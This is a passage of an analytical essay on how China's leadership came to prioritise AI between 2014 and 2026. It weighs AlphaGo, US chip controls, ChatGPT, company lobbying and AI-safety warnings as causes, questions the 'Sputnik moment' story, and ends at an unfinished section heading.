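# China's state attention to AI from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

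## What it means for a state to recognise AI, and how to tell who prompted it

Chinese state policy has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s, at first as one of many promising industries. By 2026 officials had made it a main theme of the national five-year plan, with a programme called AI Plus to spread it through the whole economy. Several developments could have prompted the change. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat a champion at the board game Go. The American government published AI strategies and later restricted sales of advanced chips to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chinese companies lobbied and invested, and in 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones. Throughout these years the safety community, a mostly American and British group of researchers and funders, warned that advanced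 AI could be catastrophic.

It matters whether those warnings contributed to China's turn towards AI, because warnings can backfire. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an attention hazard as the added risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already published. A minister who is told that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that his own country should build it first. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Landau-Taylor argued that campaigners against AI have already sped it up in this way and are about to do so again. Some people in the safety community share the worry. The strategy post *AGI Timelines in Governance* lists "Avoid publicizing AGI risk" as an option, though with only 60 per cent confidence that the advice suits one forecast of AI progress better than another.

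The usual reply is that states would notice AI anyway, because AI products are on sale, rival governments publish their strategies, and every large country has scientists who want grants. If so, keeping quiet does little to prevent state attention and deprives the public of a warning. China is the main test case because it has the second-strongest AI industry and its leaders were never the safety community's main audience. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that Chinese developers had seven of the 28 top-ranked language models in March 2026. If China's leaders became interested in AI on their own, the attention hazard looks smaller, at least for big states with their own laboratories.

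### Four levels of recognition

"Recognising AI" covers attitudes that have little to do with each other. A government can buy a million facial-recognition cameras without a thought for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It helps to separate four levels:

1. AI as one industry among many. In July 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, put AI into its Internet Plus guidelines as one of eleven fields, alongside farming and logistics.
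2. AI as a national priority. In July 2017 the State Council issued a plan devoted to AI, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
3. General AI as a stated research aim. The drafters of the 2026 five-year plan included a clause on "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the English of Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*.
4. AGI as a near and decisive prize. The best-known example is hearsay. OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

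Evidence that a state recognises AI at one level is not evidence that it does so at the next. China's 2017 national AI plan does not show that its leaders recognised AGI. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) hold that Chinese leaders at that time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

The Chinese phrase behind "general AI", *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a language model that drafts letters and writes code. Readers of a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued over which meaning was intended, and one concluded that the phrase was "genuinely ambiguous". In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan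 leaned towards the general-purpose reading. She also noted that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. If a goal appears in the five-year document but not in the one-year report, the leadership probably doesn't think it is close.

### The institutions

The Communist Party ranks above the government. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping, heads a Politburo of about two dozen members. From time to time the Politburo holds a study session, where an expert lectures the leaders on a subject and Xi then states the line to follow. Below the Politburo is the Central Committee, with roughly two hundred full members. The State Council runs the ministries, four of which matter here.

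The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on AI after 2017. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, became the dominant agency from 2020, when the Party worried that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes might weaken its control of information. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, gained influence after 2022. Singer and Sheehan trace these shifts partly through the order of signatures on regulations, which is a fair guide to bureaucratic rank in China. The planning ministry signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, ahead of five other bodies.

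Ideas reach these bodies from outside. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs research institutes. The Chinese Academy of Engineering is an elected body of senior engineers that advises the government, and its AI 2.0 research programme led to the 2017 plan. The National People's Congress, which is the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly, meet at the same time each March. Scientists and company founders hold seats in both and submit proposals there.

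Much of the money moves through guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that invest public money in favoured industries, usually alongside private capital. The first date from 2005. Singer and Sheehan count an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and they stress that this funding system predated the 2017 plan, which redirected it towards AI.

### How a proposal becomes a plan

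China has issued five-year plans since 1953 (Harris 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). The Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress reviews and approves it. A draft law of March 2026, described in Beijing Review, would write this customary order into law. The 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, followed the same order. The Central Committee approved its proposal for the plan in late October 2025 (Pei 2025, *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*). The authorities also ran a month-long online consultation that drew over 3.11 million responses. The National People's Congress received the draft on 5 March 2026 and approved it a week later.

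The China scholar Rogier Creemers described the reasoning behind this procedure in his part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues. Planners start from what Party theory calls the dominant contradiction, the basic tension of the current historical phase. In mid-2017 this was the gap between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Planners derive a series of smaller problems from this contradiction, and the state must solve them all before the country can move to the next phase. A technology gets into a plan because it helps solve problems already in that series. For AI, those problems included the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city traffic and unaccountable officials.

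Creemers did not consider the 2017 plan a moonshot, because it listed many aims, gave little detail on how to reach them, and included some phrases only to satisfy one or another part of the bureaucracy. But he also warned against dismissing such plans, because officials use real political capital to draft them and substantial funding follows. A sentence about AI in a Chinese plan might therefore record a decision by the leadership or a favour to a ministry. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing in the same brief, thought the science ministry had driven the 2017 plan because it was losing influence and AI gave it a way to stay relevant. Explanations of China's interest in AI seldom include ministerial ambition, though they probably should.

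### Inferring who or what prompted a decision

Chinese leaders deliberate mostly in private. The Politburo releases short summaries of some meetings but no minutes, and officials rarely explain in public who persuaded them of what. Anyone who names the cause of a government decision is therefore inferring it, usually from timing, documents and funding.

Dates can rule out some causes, because a cause has to come before a document is drafted, which can be many months before publication. An event of February 2026 might have changed a sentence of the 15th plan, but hardly its direction. Dates are much less useful when several possible causes arrive together. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, while Chinese growth for the year fell to 3.1 per cent and crowds protested against pandemic lockdowns. Chinese AI policy became friendlier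 to business soon afterwards, and all four developments came early enough to be the reason.

The text of a regulation can help narrow down who prompted it. In an essay for CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a method he calls reverse engineering. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements and looks for where each one first appeared, whether in Party ideology, foreign debate or Chinese scholarship. Deepfake rules, for example, began with public attention to face-swap videos, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 account. Regulators then began to worry, and the concern moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. Binding rules on such material took effect in January 2023. Top leaders contributed little to this process. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, by Sheehan,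 finds that they sometimes give high-level guidance on priorities, but that edicts from the top did not create the country's AI rules.

Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of who prompted a state than it looks, though. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a comparison of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany in which all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Because this language is so common, its appearance in a Chinese document doesn't show who introduced it. An unusual phrase or a named source is much stronger evidence.

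A slogan commits a government to almost nothing, so it reveals little about how much the government cares about AI. Spending money, reorganising ministries and giving up control reveal more. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the 2026 five-year plan against six in its 2021 predecessor. But China had already had a national AI plan for nearly four years in 2021, so the six mentions cannot mean that the state hadn't noticed AI. Tone is no more reliable than the number of mentions. Caixin Global found the 2026 plan "remarkably subdued" on AI, while The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the same plan as raising AI Plus to a top national priority.

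The 2026 signals that involve money are easier to weigh. Triolo told the DigiChina forum that some large banks were aiming for about 30 per cent growth in loans to innovative companies. Charles Sun, another contributor, pointed to a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in government purchasing. Both measures cover technology in general, so they are only partial evidence about AI. A leader's time is a stronger signal than words but a weaker one than money. Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the first time he had attended the event, which launched in 2018. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that observers saw this as a bid to lead global AI governance.

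Costly signals measure how strongly a state is committed to AI, but they cannot show who persuaded it, because the commitment looks the same whether a Go match or a memo prompted it.

### Triggers, underlying causes and channels

A trigger determines when something happens, while an underlying cause makes it likely to happen sooner or later. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens control over technology companies when it feels behind and the economy is weak, and tightens it when it feels strong. On that account, ChatGPT triggered the looser policy of 2023 by exposing the gap with American companies, and the weak economy was an underlying cause. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether, without ChatGPT, Chinese policy would have shifted a year later, when some other American model revealed the same gap, or not at all.

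Warnings about AI can be an attention hazard even if they only trigger a state's entry into the field that was bound to happen eventually. If they brought a large state in two years early, anyone who wanted those two years for safety research has lost them.

The safety community's warnings could also have influenced Beijing directly, by persuading Chinese decision-makers, or indirectly, by changing what Americans did and so prompting China to react. The American chip controls of 2022 may be an example of the indirect route. Transformer traces them partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford, and to think tanks that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. (The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*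 likewise connects the controls to the belief that restricting computing power is the way to stop a rival's progress towards AGI. The overlapping careers and grants show that these ideas were present among people involved in the policy, but not that they decided it, and the officials also had ordinary military reasons for wanting to keep advanced chips from China.

In the other version, the safety community influenced Beijing indirectly, through the AI laboratories. If *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* is right that talk of superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI, then the safety community contributed to ChatGPT and, through it, to whatever Beijing did next. This could be true even if no Western warning ever moved a Chinese official.

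### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Xi Jinping mentions robots and AI in a speech to the two academies |
| July 2015 | State Council lists AI as one of eleven fields in its Internet Plus guidelines |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul; China adopts its 13th Five-Year Plan |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year action plan for AI |
| October 2016 | White House publishes two reports on AI policy and research |
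| March 2017 | AI appears in the premier's annual work report for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China |
| July 2017 | State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan |
| October 2018 | Politburo holds a study session on AI |
| March 2021 | China adopts its 14th Five-Year Plan |
| October 2022 | United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
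| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Politburo calls for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
| July 2023 | Regulators publish softened rules for generative AI |
| October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| March 2024 | Premier's work report introduces AI Plus |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| April 2025 | Politburo holds another study session on AI |
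| August 2025 | State Council sets out AI Plus in detail |
| October 2025 | Central Committee approves its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan |
| March 2026 | National People's Congress approves the 15th Five-Year Plan |
| July 2026 | Xi speaks in person at the World AI Conference for the first time |

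## AI in Chinese state policy before AlphaGo, 2014 to early 2016

When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, China already had a small AI policy within its larger policies for manufacturing and the internet. Official documents from before the match are a baseline for judging what AlphaGo changed.

In 2006 China's State Council issued a science and technology plan that ran to 2020 and committed the state to sixteen major projects, including advanced chips, large aircraft and lunar exploration. The plan listed machine perception and service robots as frontier technologies worth researching, but AI was not one of the sixteen projects. Later planners could reuse its method of picking a few technologies, setting a date about fifteen years away, and paying for the work through large national projects.

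### Robots, the "China Brain" and Internet Plus

On 9 June 2014 Xi Jinping gave a speech to members of the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Engineering. Most of it was about innovation in general, but one paragraph was about robots. Xi said that a few days earlier he had read a document about a "robot revolution" that could open a third industrial revolution and make China the world's largest robot market. He cited a forecast by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, of a market worth trillions of dollars. He said that 3D printing and AI were advancing fast, and that some AI robots already had "a considerable degree of autonomous thinking and learning ability". He expected China to buy the most robots but worried about whether Chinese firms could make them well enough to compete, and he wanted those firms to take as much of the market as they could.

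The paragraph is unusually good evidence of what drew a Chinese leader's attention to a technology. Xi mentioned a briefing document, and the only organisation he named was a robot industry association, whose sales figures he cited. He mentioned AI as one of several technologies making robots cheaper and more capable. He ended the paragraph by saying there were many more new fields like this one.

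Xi continued to show interest in AI in late 2015. In a December 2016 interview with Zhejiang Online, *The Next 15 to 20 Years Will Be the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Li Deyi recalled that Xi had sent a letter to the World Robot Conference in November 2015. Xi had also toured a display of driverless cars at that year's World Internet Conference and asked detailed questions. Li concluded that Xi took AI very seriously. AI was fashionable by the time of the interview, and a scientist in the field had a strong incentive to say this, but both events took place before AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

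At the March 2015 session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, Robin Li, a member and the founder of the search company Baidu, proposed a national AI project called "China Brain". Meng (2015), in *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*, reported that Li submitted it with a request to let companies handle online hospital appointments.

Robin Li explained the project in a speech on 9 March, described in Zhou (2015), *Robin Li Calls for a "China Brain" Project to Advance AI*. Li argued that the United States had built its industrial lead on the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, and that China should do the same with AI. He wanted dedicated state money and a shared computing platform of several hundred thousand servers. Research groups would compete on results, which he likened to racing horses instead of having an expert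 judge them by eye. According to Perez, in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans*, Li also told reporters that the military was welcome to join because it had plenty of money and wanted the latest technology.

Li mentioned the Manhattan Project, as Sam Altman did two years later when he described an "AGI Manhattan Project" to American officials. But Li made his proposal in front of the press, and he wanted the project to produce speech recognition, medical diagnosis, driverless cars and drones. Baidu was working on several of these and would obviously have benefited.

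The government's own documents of 2015 were more modest. In May the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme to upgrade the country's factories, with smart manufacturing as its main direction. AI was part of this indirectly. *Suggestions for Developing China's AI Technology and Industry* (2016), by the Tsinghua University computer scientist Deng Zhidong, describes AI as one of the foundations of smart manufacturing.

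In July, the Internet Plus guidelines gave AI its own heading, as the last of eleven fields. The passage is short but surprisingly up to date. In DigiChina's translation, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015), the State Council called for "new computing collectives to support extra-large scale deep learning", along with large training databases of images, sound and maps. It also wanted a few Chinese companies and research teams to lead the world in AI. It assigned the work to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, with three other bodies in support.

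Some of the wording in the State Council's July guidelines is close to Robin Li's. In March he had asked for a platform for "basic AI resources and public services", and the guidelines use almost the same phrase. They also include two technologies from his list, complex-environment sensing and intelligent decision control. Sheehan looks for matches like these when he traces a regulation back to its sources, and they make Baidu a plausible contributor to the text. They don't prove that it contributed, since these were ordinary engineering terms and the ministries may have consulted the same experts as Baidu. The State Council left out what Li had wanted most, a dedicated fund and a single national project.

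The 13th Five-Year Plan covered 2016 to 2020. The National People's Congress received the draft on 5 March 2016, four days before AlphaGo's first game against Lee, and approved it on 16 March, the day after the last game. The planners listed AI among the technologies where they wanted breakthroughs, along with cloud computing, operating systems and industrial software.

### Dating the three-year AI plan

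The National Development and Reform Commission published China's first national plan devoted to AI on 23 May 2016, about ten weeks after AlphaGo defeated Lee. From the date alone, the plan might look like a response to the match.

The first sentence of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* gives its purpose as implementing an earlier policy, the State Council's Internet Plus guidelines (document 40 of 2015). The plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes its three main headings from the three items on AI in those guidelines and places nine projects under them.

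| Item in the July 2015 guidelines | Projects in the May 2016 plan |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI industries | Core technologies; shared data and computing platforms |
| Smart products in key fields | Smart homes; intelligent vehicles; unmanned systems; smart security |
| More intelligent terminal products | Smart terminals; wearable devices; robots |

Eight of the nine projects have a counterpart in the 2015 passage on AI. The exception is unmanned systems (drones and crewless boats), which a Go-playing program is unlikely to have prompted. The plan does not mention AlphaGo or games.

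The State Council had therefore decided to promote AI, and chosen most of the fields, by July 2015, at least eight months before the Seoul match and before AlphaGo's first win over a professional player that October. It is less clear when officials wrote the plan itself. *The Era of "Weak AI Plus" Has Arrived* (2016), in a Chinese science journal, reported that the planning ministry and other departments were hurrying to draw it up. The article refers to an industry report of 27 March 2016, so it was written after the match, and officials may well have been hurrying because of AlphaGo. AlphaGo did not give them the idea, but it could have led them to release the plan sooner or make it more ambitious.

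The plan's target was an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018. The Chinese wording is *qianyi ji*, literally "on the scale of a thousand *yi*", and a *yi* is 100 million. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) correctly reported the target as "more than 100 billion yuan ($15.26 billion)", but some English accounts give it as "hundreds of billions". The drafters also wanted Chinese AI as a whole to be level with the rest of the world by 2018, and ahead of it in some applications.

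### Why officials and companies wanted AI

Xi made the economic argument in his 2014 speech, where he described China's growth as fast but of poor quality because it depended on using ever more resources. The developed countries together had about a billion people, he said, and China had more than 1.3 billion. If everyone in China lived and produced as people in those countries did, the whole world's resources would not be enough for China alone. He proposed growth through new technology instead. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) likewise connects China's interest in AI to an economy that could no longer grow just by adding capital and labour.

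At a 2015 event recorded in the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *Entrepreneurs' Forum, Session 11*, the host said that factories faced rising wages and that China had been the world's largest market for robots for two years running. Chinese makers had only 30 per cent of that market and imported most of their robots' core components. He cited Germany's Industry 4.0 programme and President Obama's support for intelligent robots as signs that other countries were also acting.

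Xi also argued from history that China had to catch up. He told the academies that China had fallen behind in science after the Ming dynasty, had then lost wars to much smaller countries, and must never be a "technological vassal" of others. He saw a new technology as a chance to join a contest before others had fixed the rules, and called this "overtaking on the bend", an image from motor racing. Nine months later Robin Li used the same phrase to promote the China Brain, arguing that China was closer to the leading countries in AI research than in most other fields. He also began his case with a December 2014 Party economic conference that had stressed innovation. Li was presenting AI as the answer to a problem the leadership had already set. Creemers says this is how a technology gets into a Chinese plan.

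The foreign examples in these texts are about research funding. Li said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had supported AI for military, intelligence and medical uses since 2010. He also cited the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had an expected budget of 1.19 billion euros. He did not argue that AI might become uncontrollable, or that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else.

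An American defence strategy gave China's military its own reason to pay attention to AI. In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an effort to keep American forces ahead of their rivals, including China, with robotics, autonomous systems and big data. The Pentagon called it the Third Offset strategy, after two Cold War programmes that had used technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies. Chinese military analysts studied the strategy closely, and some came to expect that intelligent weapons would decide future wars.

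It is unclear how far this concern had reached civilian planners by early 2016. Xi had brought up military drones five months before Hagel's announcement. Li promised that AI would speed up the use of unmanned weapons, but the American spending he cited predated the Third Offset. The three-year plan did not mention the strategy, and the closest it came to military use was robots for counter-terrorism and riot control. The Third Offset probably influenced the armed forces strongly but the industrial policy of these years only weakly.

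### How high a priority AI was

AI arguably hardly mattered to the leadership at this stage. Xi named it twice in a long speech, both times while talking about robots. The state news agency Xinhua left both robots and AI out of its English summary of the speech, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025) describes AI's place in the 2015 guidelines as "just the 11th sub-item".

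The state set up a national chip fund in 2014 but nothing comparable for AI. The three-year plan listed existing budgets that AI projects might draw on, without naming a sum, and left coordination to the existing Internet Plus committee. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for brain science and intelligence technology in 2015, but it was a consortium of laboratories and did not put anyone in charge of a national programme.

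People in the field knew that China lacked a national AI strategy. Deng reported that at the March 2016 political meetings, Robin Li and Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, were still asking the government to adopt one. Writing just after the Go match, Deng himself called for a "top-level design" for AI. He wanted Chinese versions of DARPA and of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, pursued with the same determination that had given China its own nuclear weapons and satellite.

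Before AlphaGo, the Chinese state recognised AI as a promising industry but had not yet made it a national priority. None of these documents contains a programme for AGI. Even Deng, who wanted the government to do much more, thought that strong AI (roughly the same as AGI) was a long way off.

The AI 2.0 study behind the 2017 plan may have begun before or after the AlphaGo match, and an earlier start could change the baseline. Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), who had taken part in the plan as experts, dated it "2015–2030" in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*. The technology news site Synced (2020) repeated the dates in its coverage of the article. The dates would fit a study that began in 2015, but Wu and colleagues could equally have been counting from the Internet Plus guidelines.

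The Chinese Academy of Engineering may have begun its AI 2.0 study before AlphaGo, but the earliest firm date for the project is 1 September 2016, when the academy held a meeting to found the project's expert committee, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). Some work must have come before that meeting, because the science ministry had already commissioned the academy to write a strategy reaching to 2030. Pan Yunhe's article making the case for AI 2.0, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), does not date the study. Pan wrote that the academy had expanded its research on smart cities, big data and intelligent manufacturing "in recent years", and he used AlphaGo as an example of recent progress. If work on the strategy began in 2015, AlphaGo can only have helped along a national strategy that China's engineers were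 already preparing.

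## Whether AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment"

Many accounts of Chinese AI policy start with AlphaGo and call it China's "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and alarmed Americans so much that their government founded NASA and spent heavily on science education. China was supposedly shocked in the same way when a Western program won at an ancient Chinese game. But AlphaGo played two famous matches, fourteen months apart, and people who use the phrase often don't say which one they mean.

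### Seoul and Wuzhen

AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014. In March 2016 it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles. In May 2017 an improved version won all three games against Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player who then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, China. Ke said that AlphaGo had played much like a human the year before but now played "like the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017).

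Go probably originated in China more than 2,500 years ago, and was one of four arts that Chinese scholars once had to master. *AI Superpowers* (2018), by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who used to run Google's Chinese business, explains why the game mattered to AI researchers. Its rules fit into nine sentences, but the board allows more positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot win by checking them all. AlphaGo relied on deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. Companies were already using the same method to recognise faces and speech, so a Chinese official watching the match could have drawn conclusions about industry as well as about Go.

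More than 280 million people in China watched the Seoul games, according to Kai-Fu Lee. Later that month the Chinese Go Association and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence held a forum on the match in Beijing. Fortune (2016) reported that people at the forum said a Chinese team would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year.

The authorities handled the Wuzhen match differently. Local officials attended, but the government banned Chinese websites from covering the games live in any form, including text commentary and photographs. De Seta (2020) describes in *CHINA.AI* how fans got around the ban by using foreign platforms or replaying the moves on their own boards.

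### Where the phrase came from

The claim goes back to a New York Times report of 20 July 2017, the day the State Council released its national AI plan. AI Business reprinted the report as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the reporter that Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The report then mentions the Ke Jie match and the blocked broadcast. In the next sentence, the professors describe "the event" as "a sort of Sputnik moment" that opened the way for new funding.

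On its own, "the event" could mean either match, but the professors linked only the Seoul match to an effect on politicians, so they almost certainly meant that one. The reporter put no quotation marks around the Sputnik phrase, so it may have been his own. He also called AlphaGo "one of the greatest impetuses" for the plan, which allows for others. The professors were well placed to know what had moved officials, but they also worked in a field that was about to receive a great deal of public money, and a story about national shock helps justify such spending.

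Other outlets soon made the claim broader and stronger. Quartz cited the same two professors but wrote that "these Go defeats" had played a role. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) said both matches had galvanised the country's politicians. Robohub reported that many people saw the defeats as the trigger for the State Council's plan. South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* credited only Ke Jie's loss, omitting the Seoul match. Even the careful *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) went slightly beyond its source, saying that the match had immediately prompted officials to reconsider China's AI strategy, although the professors had not said how quickly this happened.

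Kai-Fu Lee's book made the phrase famous. He opened with Ke Jie in tears at the board and wrote that AlphaGo's victories had become China's "Sputnik Moment" for people in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where he had his office. He was mostly describing entrepreneurs and investors, and he admitted that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik". People who borrow the phrase usually leave out that qualification. Lee's firm invested in AI startups, so he benefited from the idea that a national race had begun. Newsweek (2019) retold his story and dated the start of the race to Ke's loss.

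A later version of the story gives Xi Jinping the leading part. The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an essay by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, attributes to Kai-Fu Lee's book an account in which Xi reacted personally to the Go champion's defeat, declared that China had to lead in AI, and set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The essay's note to this passage supports only the targets, which come from the State Council's 2017 plan. Kai-Fu Lee's discussion of the matches in his book covers the audience, the investors and the plan, but no reaction from Xi. Allison and Schmidt also date Lee Sedol's defeat to 2016 in one place and to 2017 in another. Their stated purpose was to sound an alarm about Chinese progress, and an account of Xi acting in response to the defeat suits that purpose well.

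There is better evidence that Xi took a personal interest in AI, but it doesn't involve Go. At a briefing the day after the plan's release, the vice science minister, Li Meng, said that Xi had issued written instructions on AI several times (State Council Information Office, 2017). According to Li, Xi wrote that AI would profoundly change the world and that China should seize the chance to get ahead. Li gave no dates for the instructions. Xi had spoken about AI as early as 2014, so he did not need AlphaGo to bring it to his attention.

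### Signs that the Seoul match made an impression

The best evidence from the time comes from the military. In April 2016, within weeks of Lee Sedol's defeat, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on the match and its implications for using intelligent machines in command decisions. Ding reports that the participants came from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The workshop's title named the match, so the match clearly prompted it. But the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy had already given Chinese officers a reason to study AI, and the workshop doesn't show that civilian planners were equally impressed.

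Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" peaked for the year just after AlphaGo's victory, according to a Wuzhen Institute report that Ding cites. Search volume measures public curiosity, which can reach a government indirectly, because ministers read the same news and scientists find it easier to get officials to listen.

Chinese scientists did use the match to ask for support. Deng, the Tsinghua computer scientist who wanted a Chinese DARPA, opened his 2016 proposal with AlphaGo's 4–1 win and wrote that public attention to AI had never been higher. He added that people were also talking about the singularity and human extinction, and mentioned the worries of Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. He called such ideas sensational, then made his case for a state programme. In July the mathematician E Weinan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AlphaGo marked AI's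 entry into a new era. A Chinese science journal reprinted the remark.

The ban on broadcasting Ke Jie's match at Wuzhen fits poorly with the Sputnik comparison. Sputnik changed American policy largely because the public was alarmed and politicians had to respond. A government that wanted to use Ke's defeat to rally the country would have let people watch it. The reason for the ban is unclear. Ding suggests that the authorities feared for national pride, which would mean they saw a link between AI and a country's standing. They may equally have objected to free publicity for Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 and was hoping to return.

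De Seta writes that Lee Sedol's defeat spurred the South Korean government to invest a trillion won in AI research. For China, the evidence that the match led to government funding for AI comes mainly from what two anonymous professors told a newspaper.

### What the dates allow

The State Council's plan took about a year to draft, and enough of the steps have dates to rule out some explanations.

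| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| July 2016 | State Council approves a five-year science plan; senior scientists propose a national AI programme |
| 1 September 2016 | Chinese Academy of Engineering founds an expert committee for an AI strategy to 2030 |
| October 2016 | White House publishes two reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI joins the list of national megaprojects |
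| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen |
| 8 July 2017 | State Council completes the plan |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council releases the plan |

Li Meng said at the briefing that a group of academicians led by Xu Kuangdi, a former head of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had proposed a major AI research programme in July 2016. The leadership had quickly accepted, and decided on both a national plan and a large research project. The science ministry's commission to the academy, which Fudan University recorded on 1 September, fits this account. The academy's meeting that day followed an idea approved by "the governor of China", presumably a poor translation of a national leader's title. The decision to write a plan therefore dates from the summer of 2016.

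This rules out the Ke Jie match as the cause. When Ke played in Wuzhen, experts had already been working on the plan for at least eight months, and AI had been a national megaproject for three. The State Council finished the text about six weeks after his last game, according to the dates in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Several hundred experts had taken part in the research and drafting, and both the Politburo's Standing Committee and the State Council had to approve the plan. At most, the match could have affected some late wording or the plan's publicity.

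Mistaken dates in secondary sources can obscure this order of events. Ding dates AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol to February 2016 in one passage, though he gives the correct month, March, elsewhere. He also dates the Ke Jie match to May 2016, a year too early. That error puts Ke's defeat two months before the academicians' proposal and makes it look like a plausible cause.

The mood at Wuzhen also suggests that Lee Sedol's defeat in Seoul was a greater shock than Ke Jie's. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* quotes Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to preschoolers in the town. He had felt a sense of crisis after Lee lost, but after Ke lost he was "indifferent to the results" and was thinking about how AI could help his teaching.

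Lee Sedol's match came four months before the academicians' proposal and could have prompted it, but there is some evidence against a strong effect. In the same month as the proposal, the State Council approved the five-year plan for science and innovation (State Council Information Office, 2016). Its fifteen megaprojects covered subjects such as quantum communication and neuroscience, and none was for AI as such. If the match had caused the immediate rethink that Ding describes, the plan was an obvious place for it to show.

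The omission may only mean that officials had settled the list before March and did not want to reopen it. Seven months later they added AI as a sixteenth project, so someone had changed their mind about its importance. Li said the list was meant to change as technology advanced. AlphaGo was the most visible advance of that year, but AI was also improving at speech and image recognition, where Chinese companies were strong.

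Nobody at the 2017 briefing mentioned AlphaGo. Li came closest when he said that AI now outdid the human brain in some specialised areas, including games of strategy, as everyone knew. He attributed the plan to trends in technology and to China's economic and social needs. Because he described the plan's origin in some detail, his silence about AlphaGo is some evidence against it having been a "Sputnik moment". But a vice-minister presenting a national strategy would hardly want to credit an American company, and when a reporter asked about American dominance, he replied that the plan was not meant to challenge any country.

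### The White House reports

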